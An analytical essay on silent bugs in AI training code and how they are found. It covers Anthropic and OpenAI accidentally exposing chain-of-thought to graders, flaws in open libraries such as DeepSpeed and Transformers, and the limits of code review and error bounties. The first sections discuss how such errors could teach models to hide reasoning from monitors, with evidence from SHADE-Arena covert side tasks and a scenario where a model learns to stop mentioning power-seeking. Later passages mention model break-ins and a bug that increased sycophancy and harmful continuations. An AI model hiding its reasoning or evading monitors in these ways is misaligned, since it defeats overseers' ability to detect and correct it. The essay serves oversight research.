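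*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article by the AI safety group Redwood Research, points to an earlier error of this kind that Anthropic had already reported for Opus 4.6. That error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. The Opus 4 case may not count as an error if an error is a departure from what the developers meant to compute.

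In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave new estimates for more models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes them.

| Model | Share of episodes that exposed the reasoning and went into training |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that the model trained on. thezvi describes all the new estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone, "only to discover additional sources". The table therefore probably reflects several errors of the same kind, some of which remained after others were found.

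In April, Anthropic did not know whether the leak had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned. By August, according to thezvi, the company believed the leak had substantially damaged monitoring. The main evidence is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

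This evidence is weaker than it may seem because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. In a different test, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret when an investigator tried to extract it over a long conversation. Only a second training run without the leak could separate the leak's effect from that of greater capability.

The effect could also continue after the error is fixed, because Anthropic begins training new models partly on transcripts from older ones. A model trained with correct code might still learn from them to leave things out of its reasoning.

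### How hard the error was to find

Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have changed its processes after the first error in Opus 4.6, and that similar lapses could be disastrous with more powerful models. It guessed that many groups had written training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. If so, Anthropic's staff had the same problem as users of an open library.

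According to Redwood, an auditor who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have noticed the error. If 8% of inputs contained the error, the chance that 100 random inputs would all lack it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. Redwood also thought that a few hours' work could have revealed the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, before it reached Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August figures make this doubtful for Opus 4.6. If only 0.2% of episodes exposed the reasoning, an auditor who read 100 episodes would have had an 18% chance of seeing one that did, and would have needed to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Reading a few episodes from every training task would have worked better, because the error was concentrated in certain tasks.

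Redwood also suggested a small automated test that doesn't require anyone to read transcripts. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and recalculates the reward. The difference should be zero, so if the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. Redwood estimated that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

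Anthropic does not seem to have replied directly to the article, but its August figures show that it kept looking for leaks. Redwood also partly defended the company, arguing that its case for the model's safety relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority, and that Anthropic probably took more care with the checks it did rely on.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

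In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its training from shaping the chain of thought. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account. Some of the language models that scored transcripts during training had seen the reasoning of the models being trained. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the latter's episodes. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. Unlike almost every other error in this history, this one was found without anyone first noticing a symptom.

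OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking the mistake had done little harm. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Second, a score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

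Redwood mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But it also described how serious damage could go undetected by both tests. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes the model only in those. The average grader score and the general monitoring score would hardly change, yet the model could learn never to mention the desire. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this kind.

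In this scenario, the penalised trajectories make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, an arithmetic error.) Whether so few could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. In a footnote, Redwood guesses that the total was ten trillion tokens. It also assumes that the reasoning could have changed up to 1% of the faulty grader's scores without anyone noticing. On those assumptions, the mistake could have affected training on up to 1.5 billion tokens.

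OpenAI also deliberately graded the chain of thought in experiments, all but one of which used more affected samples than any released model had. The properties it studied, including how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but noted that a rare admission of a bad motive might disappear faster.

OpenAI edited its post to answer Redwood's most important questions. Its staff also told Redwood that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. People who judge training code by measured behaviour could reasonably be reassured by OpenAI's results. But measured behaviour is weaker evidence here than it was for gradient accumulation, because this error can change what the measurements reveal.

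Redwood considers it plausible that ordinary training on outputs harms the chain of thought more than these small amounts of accidental grading do. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but that the accidental grading is not the main reason.

### A training error that made a model less safe

The August report also described a silent error that Anthropic's staff caught before it reached a finished model. They had built a dataset to teach a model to admit its mistakes. Each example began with bad behaviour written into the assistant's part of the conversation, followed by an honest admission of it. Training should have counted only the admission towards the loss, but a bug gave all the assistant's turns a weight of 1, so the model also learned to produce the bad behaviour.

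According to the passage thezvi quotes, the model got worse on measures of harmlessness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also became more likely to continue harmful behaviour that someone had written into its turn, doing so roughly twice as often as Mythos Preview at a comparable point in training. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the faulty dataset, producing the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

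This is among the clearest evidence against the view that silent errors matter little, because an error in the loss weights, similar to a failed mask, measurably worsened safety behaviour. It is also good evidence that company teams do better with their own training code. They tested behaviour partway through training and had an unaffected earlier model for comparison, which few users of an open library have. They also had the resources to discard part of a training run.

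### Private and open code compared

Far fewer people can look at a company's code than at an open library's. Redwood's praise of OpenAI shows that even well-informed outsiders had no way to check. But people inside the company can see much more than the users of an open library, because they have the code, the settings and the logs of past runs in one place. OpenAI could therefore scan its old runs and estimate how much of the training was affected, which the maintainers of an open library could not do for their users' runs.

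Companies also have stronger reasons to look for errors, since a weak model loses them customers, and some of their staff work full-time on safety. But this doesn't help much if nothing prompts staff to look in the right place, and the errors that companies found late resemble the ones academic researchers missed. The faulty loss weights made test results worse, and staff caught them during training. Exposed reasoning affected one model after another. It did not make test results worse, and could even have made transcripts look more honest.

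Neither company has published a history of its code, so it is hard to tell how long the private errors lasted. An early version of Opus 4.6 was in use in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so the error disclosed in April was probably at least three months old. Leaks of some kind affected seven Claude models. The April error may still have lasted less time than DeepSpeed's dropped gradients (19 months) or the loss-normalisation error (three years).

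Other faults in Anthropic's private systems lasted longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one that went on for eleven months. In another case, filters that should have removed a set of transcripts about deceptive models from the training data failed for several model generations, and staff found out only while investigating a recent model's behaviour. These cases don't suggest that private teams reliably find silent errors within weeks.

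When someone fixes an open library, anyone can read the faulty code and test whether their own settings were affected, but no one can contact all the users. A company with its own training code knows which of its models are affected, but its customers learn about the error only if the company tells them, and they can't check its description.

### What companies leave out

The comparison is weak mainly because companies choose what to disclose. thezvi was encouraged by how many embarrassing failures Anthropic had reported voluntarily, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check whether it was. Even Anthropic's admission that it exposed the reasoning ends with a note that it had removed some content to protect intellectual property. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's report on a different set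 of incidents, leaves out details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. That is a good reason, but readers still have less to check.

Voluntary disclosure also makes careful companies look worse. OpenAI could report its mistake because it had scanned its old runs. A company that never scans has nothing to report, so its record looks the same as that of a company with no errors.

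The two sets of errors also differ in kind. The open-source errors were mostly in the arithmetic of training, while the companies disclosed errors in data and in what was passed to the reward code. Private code may contain arithmetic errors that nobody has found or published. A research group using an open library could pass the model's reasoning to its reward function, and nobody would call that an error if the group had never intended to hide it.

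### Incident reports and outside audits

Mandatory incident reports would give companies less choice about which errors to disclose. For each error, a company would have to state when the error entered the code, when and how someone found it, and which models and what share of their training it affected. Researchers could then compare how long errors took to find with the histories of open libraries. The rules would also need to make companies run certain scans and publish the results even when the scans found nothing, so that readers could distinguish code that had passed the scans from code that nobody had checked.

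Reports cover only errors that somebody has found, so outside audits would still be necessary. Some precedents exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined whether agents might act against their developers, not whether the training code was correct.

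The terms of access vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. They agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's warning thresholds.

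Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems. After three break-ins to real computer systems by its models came to light, Anthropic was gathering material for METR when it found transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, about seven months old. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

An audit of training code could start with Redwood's test. The auditors would choose episodes at random from every training task, change the reasoning and recalculate the reward on the company's computers. They could publish the share of affected episodes without revealing the code or the total amount of training.

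To compare paid teams with volunteers, auditors could plant the same errors in private copies of a company's code and an open library. They would then give each copy to people who normally work on that code, with the same amount of time and no hint of what to look for. If each copy contained 20 errors, and one group found 16 while the other found 6, that would be strong evidence that the first group was better. A result of 12 against 9 could easily be chance. Some of the planted errors should improve the test scores, since both groups seem most likely to miss those.

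## Whether a fix reaches users and published results

Even if the many users of an open library find an error and the maintainers fix it within days, much of the damage can remain. A company can move all its teams to a corrected version of its training code, but the maintainers of an open library can only publish a release, which people may not install. Other libraries may contain the same mistake in their own code, and the fix doesn't correct papers, models and datasets already produced with the faulty code.

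### From one library to the next

In October 2024, Hugging Face corrected how Transformers averages losses, after Unsloth had publicised the error. verl's developers corrected the same mistake 13 months later. In April 2026, 18 months after Hugging Face's fix, Limozin and colleagues found the mistake still present in OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, and sent OpenRLHF a fix.

It is unclear whether either project has since corrected it. OpenRLHF's news list, which runs to September 2026, mentions no such correction, but the list mostly covers new methods and features, so a small repair might not appear there.

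The delay occurred because these libraries had their own loss code. Installing a newer Transformers did not change that code, so somebody had to notice the mistake again in each library. Forks add more copies of the code to correct. MARTI and LMM-R1, for example, both began as forks of OpenRLHF's whole code base, and a correction to OpenRLHF reaches them only if their developers bring it over.

The DeepSpeed bug that dropped gradients is easier to correct downstream because TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory import DeepSpeed instead of copying its code. A user of any of the three gets the fix by installing DeepSpeed 0.19.0.

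Even within Transformers, the 2024 fix was incomplete. It counted the tokens in all the micro-batches on one GPU, but a user, sbwww, pointed out that the trainer still averaged across GPUs regardless of their token counts. OpenRLHF's error took the same form. The Transformers trainer now counts tokens across GPUs by default.

The fix also depended on each model's file, which specifies whether the model can use the token total. In version 4.57, a year after the repair, the files for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 marked both models as unable to use it. The trainer divided by the number of accumulation steps instead, so people who trained these models with plain Transformers were probably still getting the old average of averages.

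### Why people stay on old versions

Upgrading a training library takes work and can make results worse. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, version 0.10.2 removed the library's old setting names, so users have to rewrite every script that launches a training run. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a team reports that its automatic tests showed worse reward curves with a new version of the text generator. The team suspected a change in how vLLM samples tokens. Changing versions partway through an experiment would make the earlier and later runs hard to compare, so anyone with a half-finished experiment has good reason to pin the exact release of each package.

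Pinned versions can also delay the maintainers' own fixes. TRL can compute GRPO's loss with its own code or with Liger, a separate library of faster GPU routines. The two routes divided the loss differently for three variants of GRPO, so kashif (2026), in *[GRPO] Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path* drafted a fix. It needed a feature that Liger's developers had written but not yet released. The draft opens with a warning not to merge it until Liger publishes a release and TRL raises the Liger version it requires.

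Sometimes people go back to a faulty version on purpose. The 2024 fix passed a new value, `num_items_in_batch`, to the loss function, and some users' programs stopped with an error. On Hugging Face's forum, laurb (2024) wanted to know how a custom loss function should use the value. A reply in the thread had suggested installing Transformers 4.45.2, the last version before the fix, which would have stopped the crash but brought back the silent error. laurb replied that this didn't answer the question, because the new value had to be there for a reason.

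Other users had the same difficulty. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee asked whether to divide a custom loss by the new value, thinking it was the number of examples. It is the number of tokens the model has to predict. The only reply came from someone with the same questions. Hugging Face now answers them in its documentation with a short program that sums the losses and divides once by the token total.

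### Repairs that cause new errors

In November 2025, Unsloth corrected a loss that was too small for some models that process images as well as text. According to mmathew23 (2025), in *fix qwen3 vl gradient accumulation*, the models included Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and the cause was the fallback in Transformers 4.57. Unsloth replaces parts of the Transformers trainer with its own code, which had already scaled the loss. The two models' files marked them as unable to use the token total, so the trainer also divided the loss by the number of accumulation steps.

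In the earlier example of two micro-batches with 10 and 90 tokens, the correct loss is 1.10. Dividing again by the two accumulation steps gives 0.55, and with eight steps the loss would be an eighth of the correct size. Unsloth's developers had diagnosed the original error but still ran into a related one, because someone else controlled the code that did the second division.

The error probably did only modest harm, because the relative weights of the tokens were right and Adam largely cancels a constant change in the size of the gradient. It did make the training loss differ from the loss on held-out data, which a careful user could notice. mmathew23's repair made Unsloth ignore the models' declaration, and the two losses matched again.

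In May 2026, Unsloth added a test meant to catch a repeat of the problem. According to its description, the test applies Unsloth's changes to an ordinary trainer and checks that this raises no error and that applying them twice is harmless. The test would catch a crash but miss a loss that was half the correct size. Comparing the loss with that of one full batch would be a better test.

The 2024 fix seems to have introduced a worse error for people who use label smoothing, a setting that gives a little of the target probability to tokens other than the correct one. The new trainer stopped dividing the loss by the number of accumulation steps because the loss function was supposed to divide by the token total instead. But the label-smoothing code still averaged over each micro-batch, so the loss was divided by neither the number of steps nor the token total. Using a development version of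 Transformers 5.13, a user trained a tiny model on batches of eight, first in one pass and then as eight micro-batches of one. The first gradient norm was 0.33 in one pass and 2.95 with accumulation, about nine times as large. Before the fix, these settings would have produced only the old weighting error. Gradients this inflated would reach the fixed limit for gradient clipping far too often, and Adam can't undo the excess clipping.

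Smaller faults followed. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 saw a much larger loss with accumulation than without it, and the difference disappeared in the next development version. Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` not being an integer* fixed a crash on machines with several GPUs. In 2026, Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the token count, which could include a sequence's first token even though the model never predicts it. For two samples of 11 and 101 tokens, the count would be 112 instead of 110, which makes the loss about 2% too low but does not change the tokens' relative weights.

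This makes the date a fix was merged a poor estimate of when users began to get correct results, though it is not a reason to leave the original error in place.

### Papers that used the faulty code

Three of the five papers appeared at two of the largest machine-learning conferences, LUFFY at NeurIPS 2025 and ReLIFT and SRFT at ICLR 2026. Limozin and colleagues cite the other two, Prefix-RFT and HPT, as preprints. It is unclear whether any of the five has been corrected since April 2026.

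The papers would need different corrections. LUFFY could rerun one baseline with repaired code, but Prefix-RFT reused the old numbers and would have to be updated too. Only the ReLIFT and HPT researchers can confirm that they used the faulty code. A software update would not change SRFT's learning rate. Limozin and colleagues name seven other methods whose SFT baselines may need the same check.

Leaving the baselines uncorrected is hard to justify on grounds of expense. SFT needs much less computation than reinforcement learning, and the DeepSpeed error gives no reason to repeat the mixed-policy runs. But a researcher who reruns the baseline may find that the paper's main claim no longer holds, and gets little credit for reporting it.

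Researchers can correct a paper on arXiv, where most of these papers first appeared, by posting a revised version at any time. They can also withdraw the paper, and earlier versions remain available in either case. Another place for a correction is OpenReview, the website both conferences use to show reviews and discussion beside accepted papers. Neither kind of correction alerts people who have already cited the paper, and someone who copies a baseline from a later paper's table may never open the original.

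### A scoring error in shared data

Datasets spread much as code does. UltraFeedback is a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 scored and criticised in writing. Late in 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the answers by overall score and found bad ones with the highest possible score, 10, despite very negative written criticism. Argilla soon identified hundreds of cases and reported them to the dataset's developers, who corrected the scores that December.

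The error was more harmful than the same number of random mistakes would have been, because Hugging Face's team prepared the data for preference training by taking the answer with the highest overall score as the preferred one. A bad answer with a false 10 always ranked first or tied for first, so it nearly always became the one the model learned to imitate. Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B-β on this version of the data, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for the preference-trained models in its Tülu 2 family. Both were popular starting points for other people's work.

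Zephyr still did well on standard tests with perhaps one in a hundred of its training comparisons wrong, which fits the view that most errors matter little. Argilla's own model, Notus, scored slightly higher on one of these tests, but this is weak evidence about the bug's effect because Argilla had also switched from the overall score to an average of separate ratings, which changed the preferred answer in about half the comparisons.

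Correcting the original dataset did not correct the copies that people had already filtered, reformatted and published under other names. It also did not change the models that had already been trained. Argilla found the problem by reading examples, which users of any copy could also have done.

### What an advisory could contain

The CVE programme gives each publicly reported security vulnerability a number, and a public record lists the affected versions. Services such as GitHub's Dependabot check a project's dependencies against these records and alert its owner to a match. The programme covers only security flaws, so a bug that merely produces wrong gradients does not qualify.

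Release notes are a weak way to warn users about an error. DeepSpeed titled its April 2026 fix "Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm". A user who skimmed that title could easily conclude that only a number in the log had been wrong, when training had actually discarded most of each batch.

An advisory for the same error might look like this. ZeRO is DeepSpeed's system for splitting training across GPUs.

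| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | DeepSpeed 0.15.2 up to, but not including, 0.19.0 |
| Affected settings | ZeRO stage 1 or 2, optimizer in CPU memory, gradient accumulation |
| Fault | Most micro-batches' gradients never reach the optimizer |
| Visible signs | Gradient norm too low; loss still falls |
| Measured effect | About five points lost in SFT on mathematics; effect on safety behaviour unknown |
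| Libraries exposed | TRL, OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory |
| Check for old runs | Look up the version and settings; if they match, repeat a short run without offloading |

The row on settings matters most, because an alert based on the version alone would go to many people whose runs were unaffected. When training starts, a small program could check the user's version and settings against the advisory list and print a warning only if both matched. The last row has no real equivalent in security, where upgrading fixes the vulnerability, because results already produced with a training error remain wrong after the upgrade.

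Python's package index already has a cruder tool, which lets maintainers "yank" a bad release. The usual installer, pip, then skips that release unless a user asks for that exact version, in which case it prints a warning. Yanking every affected version of DeepSpeed would have withdrawn about a year and a half of releases because of one combination of settings.

Maintainers would do most of the work of preparing advisories. DeepSpeed's developers fixed at least four kinds of gradient error in 2026. The latest fix, *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, corrected an error in which one part of a combined loss was not divided by the number of accumulation steps. Finding the affected versions and settings for each error would take hours that they could spend on repairs, and users who receive too many warnings stop reading them. Advisories might therefore cover only errors that change the trained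 model under common settings, and the person who reports the error could write the first draft.

Disputes over what counts as an error are harder to avoid. In *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, a user asks whether Hugging Face averages over tokens on purpose and suggests averaging within each example first. A proposed change to TRL involves a similar disagreement over whether the paper on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, calls for averaging over the whole batch or within each prompt. A maintainer who considers the current behaviour a design choice will not want to publish an advisory about it.

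An advisory can avoid that argument by reporting that two versions compute different losses from the same data and giving the formulas, without using the word "error". Developers can also reduce the ambiguity in advance. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* requires every loss function to specify whether it averages over tokens or sequences, and the library then normalises over the whole batch accordingly. If the result still changes with micro-batch size, nobody can plausibly call that a design choice.

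### Measuring adoption

Two libraries that lagged behind and a handful of forum threads are too little evidence to show how quickly fixes usually spread. Researchers could measure this by taking a random sample of public projects that depend on DeepSpeed and checking each month which version each one installs. With 200 projects, the estimated share that had moved to a repaired version would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The package index's download counts by version could also help, though automatic builds inflate them.

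Version numbers don't show whether copied code includes a fix. For forks and for libraries with their own loss functions, the researchers would have to run a test, such as the one with 10 and 90 tokens, on successive releases. To track published results, they could check every paper that cites LUFFY after April 2026 and count how many reuse its old SFT scores, how many rerun the baseline and how many mention the error.

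Merging a fix would come close to fully correcting the error if nine in ten active projects had the fix within six months and new papers had stopped using the old scores. If half the projects still lacked it after a year, finding errors faster would help less than its supporters expect. Maintainers could also test whether advisories help fixes spread by issuing them for a randomly chosen half of their next fixes and comparing how fast each half spread.

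## What review by people catches

If a reviewer catches an error before the maintainers merge it, nobody has to track it down later in forks, pinned versions and published tables. Many open-source projects have a second person read each pull request. Studies of code review in ordinary software give some idea of what these reviewers notice.

### What reviewers comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied code review at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered its survey, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of 570 comments from a random sample of review discussions were about defects. Twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

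Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) also used Microsoft's data in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. They found that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

The title of that paper claims more than this figure can support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that a share of comments is not a detection rate. Suppose a change contains one bug and the reviewer leaves seven comments, one of them about the bug. Only 14% of the comments concern defects, but the reviewer has found the only bug. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would also need to know how many bugs the reviewers missed.

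Most defects in Bacchelli and Bird's sample were simple. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong condition in an if statement, and only six concerned high-level problems. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other goal of review. Some admitted that in unfamiliar code they looked only for obvious bugs.

Reviewers learn fairly quickly. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the third review. But the programmers rated only the comments they received, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers missed silent errors that the programmers didn't know about either.

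### Whether well-reviewed code has fewer bugs

McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, studied how code review related to later defects in three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Components tended to have more defects after release if fewer of their changes were reviewed, if reviewers took little part in discussion, or if reviewers lacked expertise. The team had earlier estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component, and low participation with up to five. A quick approval therefore seems to offer much less protection than a real discussion.

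*Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* similarly found that, in six releases of Qt and OpenStack, a module was more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of its reviewers lacked expertise in it.

These are correlations, and neglect of a module may cause both its poor reviews and its poor code. The studies also counted only defects that somebody noticed after release, which leaves out most silent errors.

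### How the faulty DeepSpeed change got through

The pull request that made DeepSpeed drop gradients should have been easy to review. According to DeepSpeed's description, it made a counter start from the same value in two places and corrected the condition for copying gradients. The change probably took only a few lines, and Czerwonka and colleagues found that comments became noticeably less useful only when a review covered 20 or more files. The diff (the display of changed lines) must also have shown the faulty branch, because the change rewrote its condition. Microsoft's reviewers pointed out wrong conditions more often than any other kind of defect.

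But the description could have misled a reviewer who trusted it. According to the description, the code copies gradients to a buffer at the first micro-batch and accumulates them there afterward, and the new code seems to do this. To see the mistake, a reviewer had to know that the sum stayed on the GPU, which was not in the description.

The contributor worked through an example with four micro-batches but tracked only the counter. Tracking the gradients too would have exposed the error. If the four gradients were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the optimizer should receive their sum, 10, but the new code would have passed on at most 5 (the first plus the last). The description mentions no test.

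The change's two co-author credits are weak evidence that anyone else read it closely. GitHub can credit anyone who adds a commit to the branch as a co-author, even if the commit only merges in other recent work.

DeepSpeed's 2026 fix links to the comment that pointed out the error. The comment probably dates from October 2024, judging by its number. If so, the error took about a month to find and then went unfixed for another year and a half because nobody acted on the comment.

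Limozin gave the reviewers of the 2026 repair much better evidence. The pull request included a plot of the gradient norm in four runs, one each with the faulty code, the repaired code, DeepSpeed with the optimizer on the GPU, and verl. Even a reviewer who didn't understand the offloading code could see that the last three agreed.

Other contributors to DeepSpeed have also supplied evidence that is easy to check. The person who fixed the averaging error in a different optimizer that spring gave a formula for the missing share of the gradient, (N − 1)/N × 1/k for N GPUs and k micro-batches. A reviewer can test its prediction, which is 22% for eight GPUs and four micro-batches. For DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO stage 1 and add stage 2 support with DeepCompile*, the developers used a public tool to compare loss values, speed and memory use. DeepSpeed's *fix #7188* includes before-and-after plots from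 a user whose loss fell to 0 at the third step. If in 2024 the project had required a numerical comparison for every change to gradient code, the contributor would probably have found the error before anyone else.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers needed different knowledge to find each of the four main errors in this history. Finding the wrong KL gradient took calculus but no understanding of GPUs, while finding the dropped gradients took an understanding of GPUs but no calculus. To find the loss-normalisation error, a reviewer had to know both places where the code divided and the average they were supposed to produce. Finding the precision mismatch required knowing how 16-bit rounding affects clipping.

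Few people know all of this. A project could ask one reviewer to check the formula and another to follow the data between devices, but they still couldn't consider every combination of settings. In DeepSpeed's source code, the optimizer class that dropped the gradients has at least ten on/off options, which allow at least 1,024 combinations.

### Formal inspection

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised a slower method, code inspection, in which a group reads the code line by line in long meetings. Coding Horror's *Code Reviews* repeats companies' claims that defects fell by 90% after an AT&T organisation introduced reviews, and that an IBM project with 11 levels of inspection had about 1% of the errors normally expected.

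In *The best ways to find bugs in your code*, Burke cites estimates by the software researcher Capers Jones, who compared design inspection, code inspection, quality assurance and testing. The best method found 68% of bugs when used alone, and all four together found 99% on average.

These figures are second-hand, and the AT&T comparison was between two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the difference. The 99% also looks too high. Even if four methods missed bugs independently, each would have to match the best one's 68% for them to catch 99% together, and Knight and Leveson's results make independence unlikely.

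A larger problem is that a detection rate can't include undiscovered errors. Suppose an inspection finds 68 of the 100 bugs eventually discovered in a program. If the program has another 50 silent errors that nobody discovers, the true rate is 68 out of 150, or 45%.

Inspection also takes a lot of time. If four people read 150 lines an hour together, a file of 2,000 lines takes about 53 person-hours, not counting preparation. Bacchelli and Bird cite an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took, and meetings would be even harder to schedule for maintainers spread over several time zones. Inspecting whole libraries is unrealistic when the code changes every week. But the part that averages the loss and accumulates gradients may be only a few hundred lines long, and four people could inspect 300 lines in two hours.

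### Checks after publication

Some journals examine code as part of peer review. The Journal of Open Source Software asks reviewers to install a package, try its functions and look for documentation and tests. ERROR (2025), a programme that pays people to find mistakes in published research, praises the psychologist Simine Vazire for introducing detailed checks for errors and reproducibility at the journal Psychological Science.

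A reproducibility check usually means running a paper's code on its data to see whether it produces the published numbers. This can reveal a missing file or a mistyped result, but not an error in a library that both the original run and the rerun use. A journal that reran LUFFY's SFT baseline with the same version of DeepSpeed would have confirmed the low score.

Rebuilding the work with different code is a much stronger check. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on training models to summarise text, using a pipeline written entirely from scratch, and listed more than 20 implementation details that matter to the result. Reviewers of other libraries can check code against such a list item by item, which is easier than reading unfamiliar code and hoping to notice a mistake.

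Limozin and colleagues found DeepSpeed's error through a comparison of this kind, which was part of Limozin's master's thesis. The comparison took little computing. They estimate that one SFT run on Qwen takes 2.43 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. If a GPU like theirs performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, one run needs about 17 GPU-hours. Most of the effort was probably people working out why two libraries gave different results.

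### Paying people to find errors

The psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues started ERROR with money from the University of Bern. The programme pays specialists to check influential papers, a method borrowed from software companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws. Both the reviewer and the paper's authors can receive a bonus even if the errors are minor. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, the errors that count include code that does something other than what the paper describes. Under that rule, the length division in PPO trainers would qualify if a paper had used one of those trainers, but GRPO's KL gradient would not, because the code follows the published pseudocode.

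Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* reproduces a May 2024 article by Elson, whose team reviews a paper only if its authors agree. By then the team had sent almost 60 invitations, and 13 groups of authors had accepted. Careful researchers may be more willing to accept, so the error rate among these papers could be lower than in the literature as a whole.

The published reviews have had mixed results. In the first, the psychologist Russell Poldrack checked a tenth of the papers in a literature review by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack found only minor errors, including a coding mistake in one figure, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had trainees recheck every paper. They found more mistakes but also made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both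 made the same mistake somewhere and missed it.

In January 2025, ERROR reported a major error in a 2018 paper on racial bias and police use of lethal force, which affected one of the paper's core conclusions. The reviewer, Will Lowe, had reproduced the analysis. A researcher whose comment ERROR shared thought the error sounded like a common mistake, dividing an outcome by population to try to control for population. If so, this was another case of a wrong denominator that produced believable numbers. The authors accepted the finding publicly and thanked the reviewers.

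Two reviews are too few to show how many errors such a programme finds per hour. *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a talk by Elson, says that ERROR's organisers want to estimate its benefits and costs. It also says that people discover most errors by coincidence.

A programme that pays people to check papers would have difficulty finding errors in shared training code. Someone paid to check LUFFY could have read all the code its researchers wrote without finding DeepSpeed's mistake, which was in a package two layers below. A bounty for errors in the library itself would give people a reason to look there, but it would need clear rules for separating errors from design choices.

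### Who gains from finding an error

Without a bounty, the person who finds an error often gets little for it. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had repeated an AI study and failed to match its results. A journal rejected Mitchell's paper for lack of novelty. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan describes a form on which anyone could anonymously report mistakes in his own research. The form drew one submission, which led to a published correction. Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, now offers payment.

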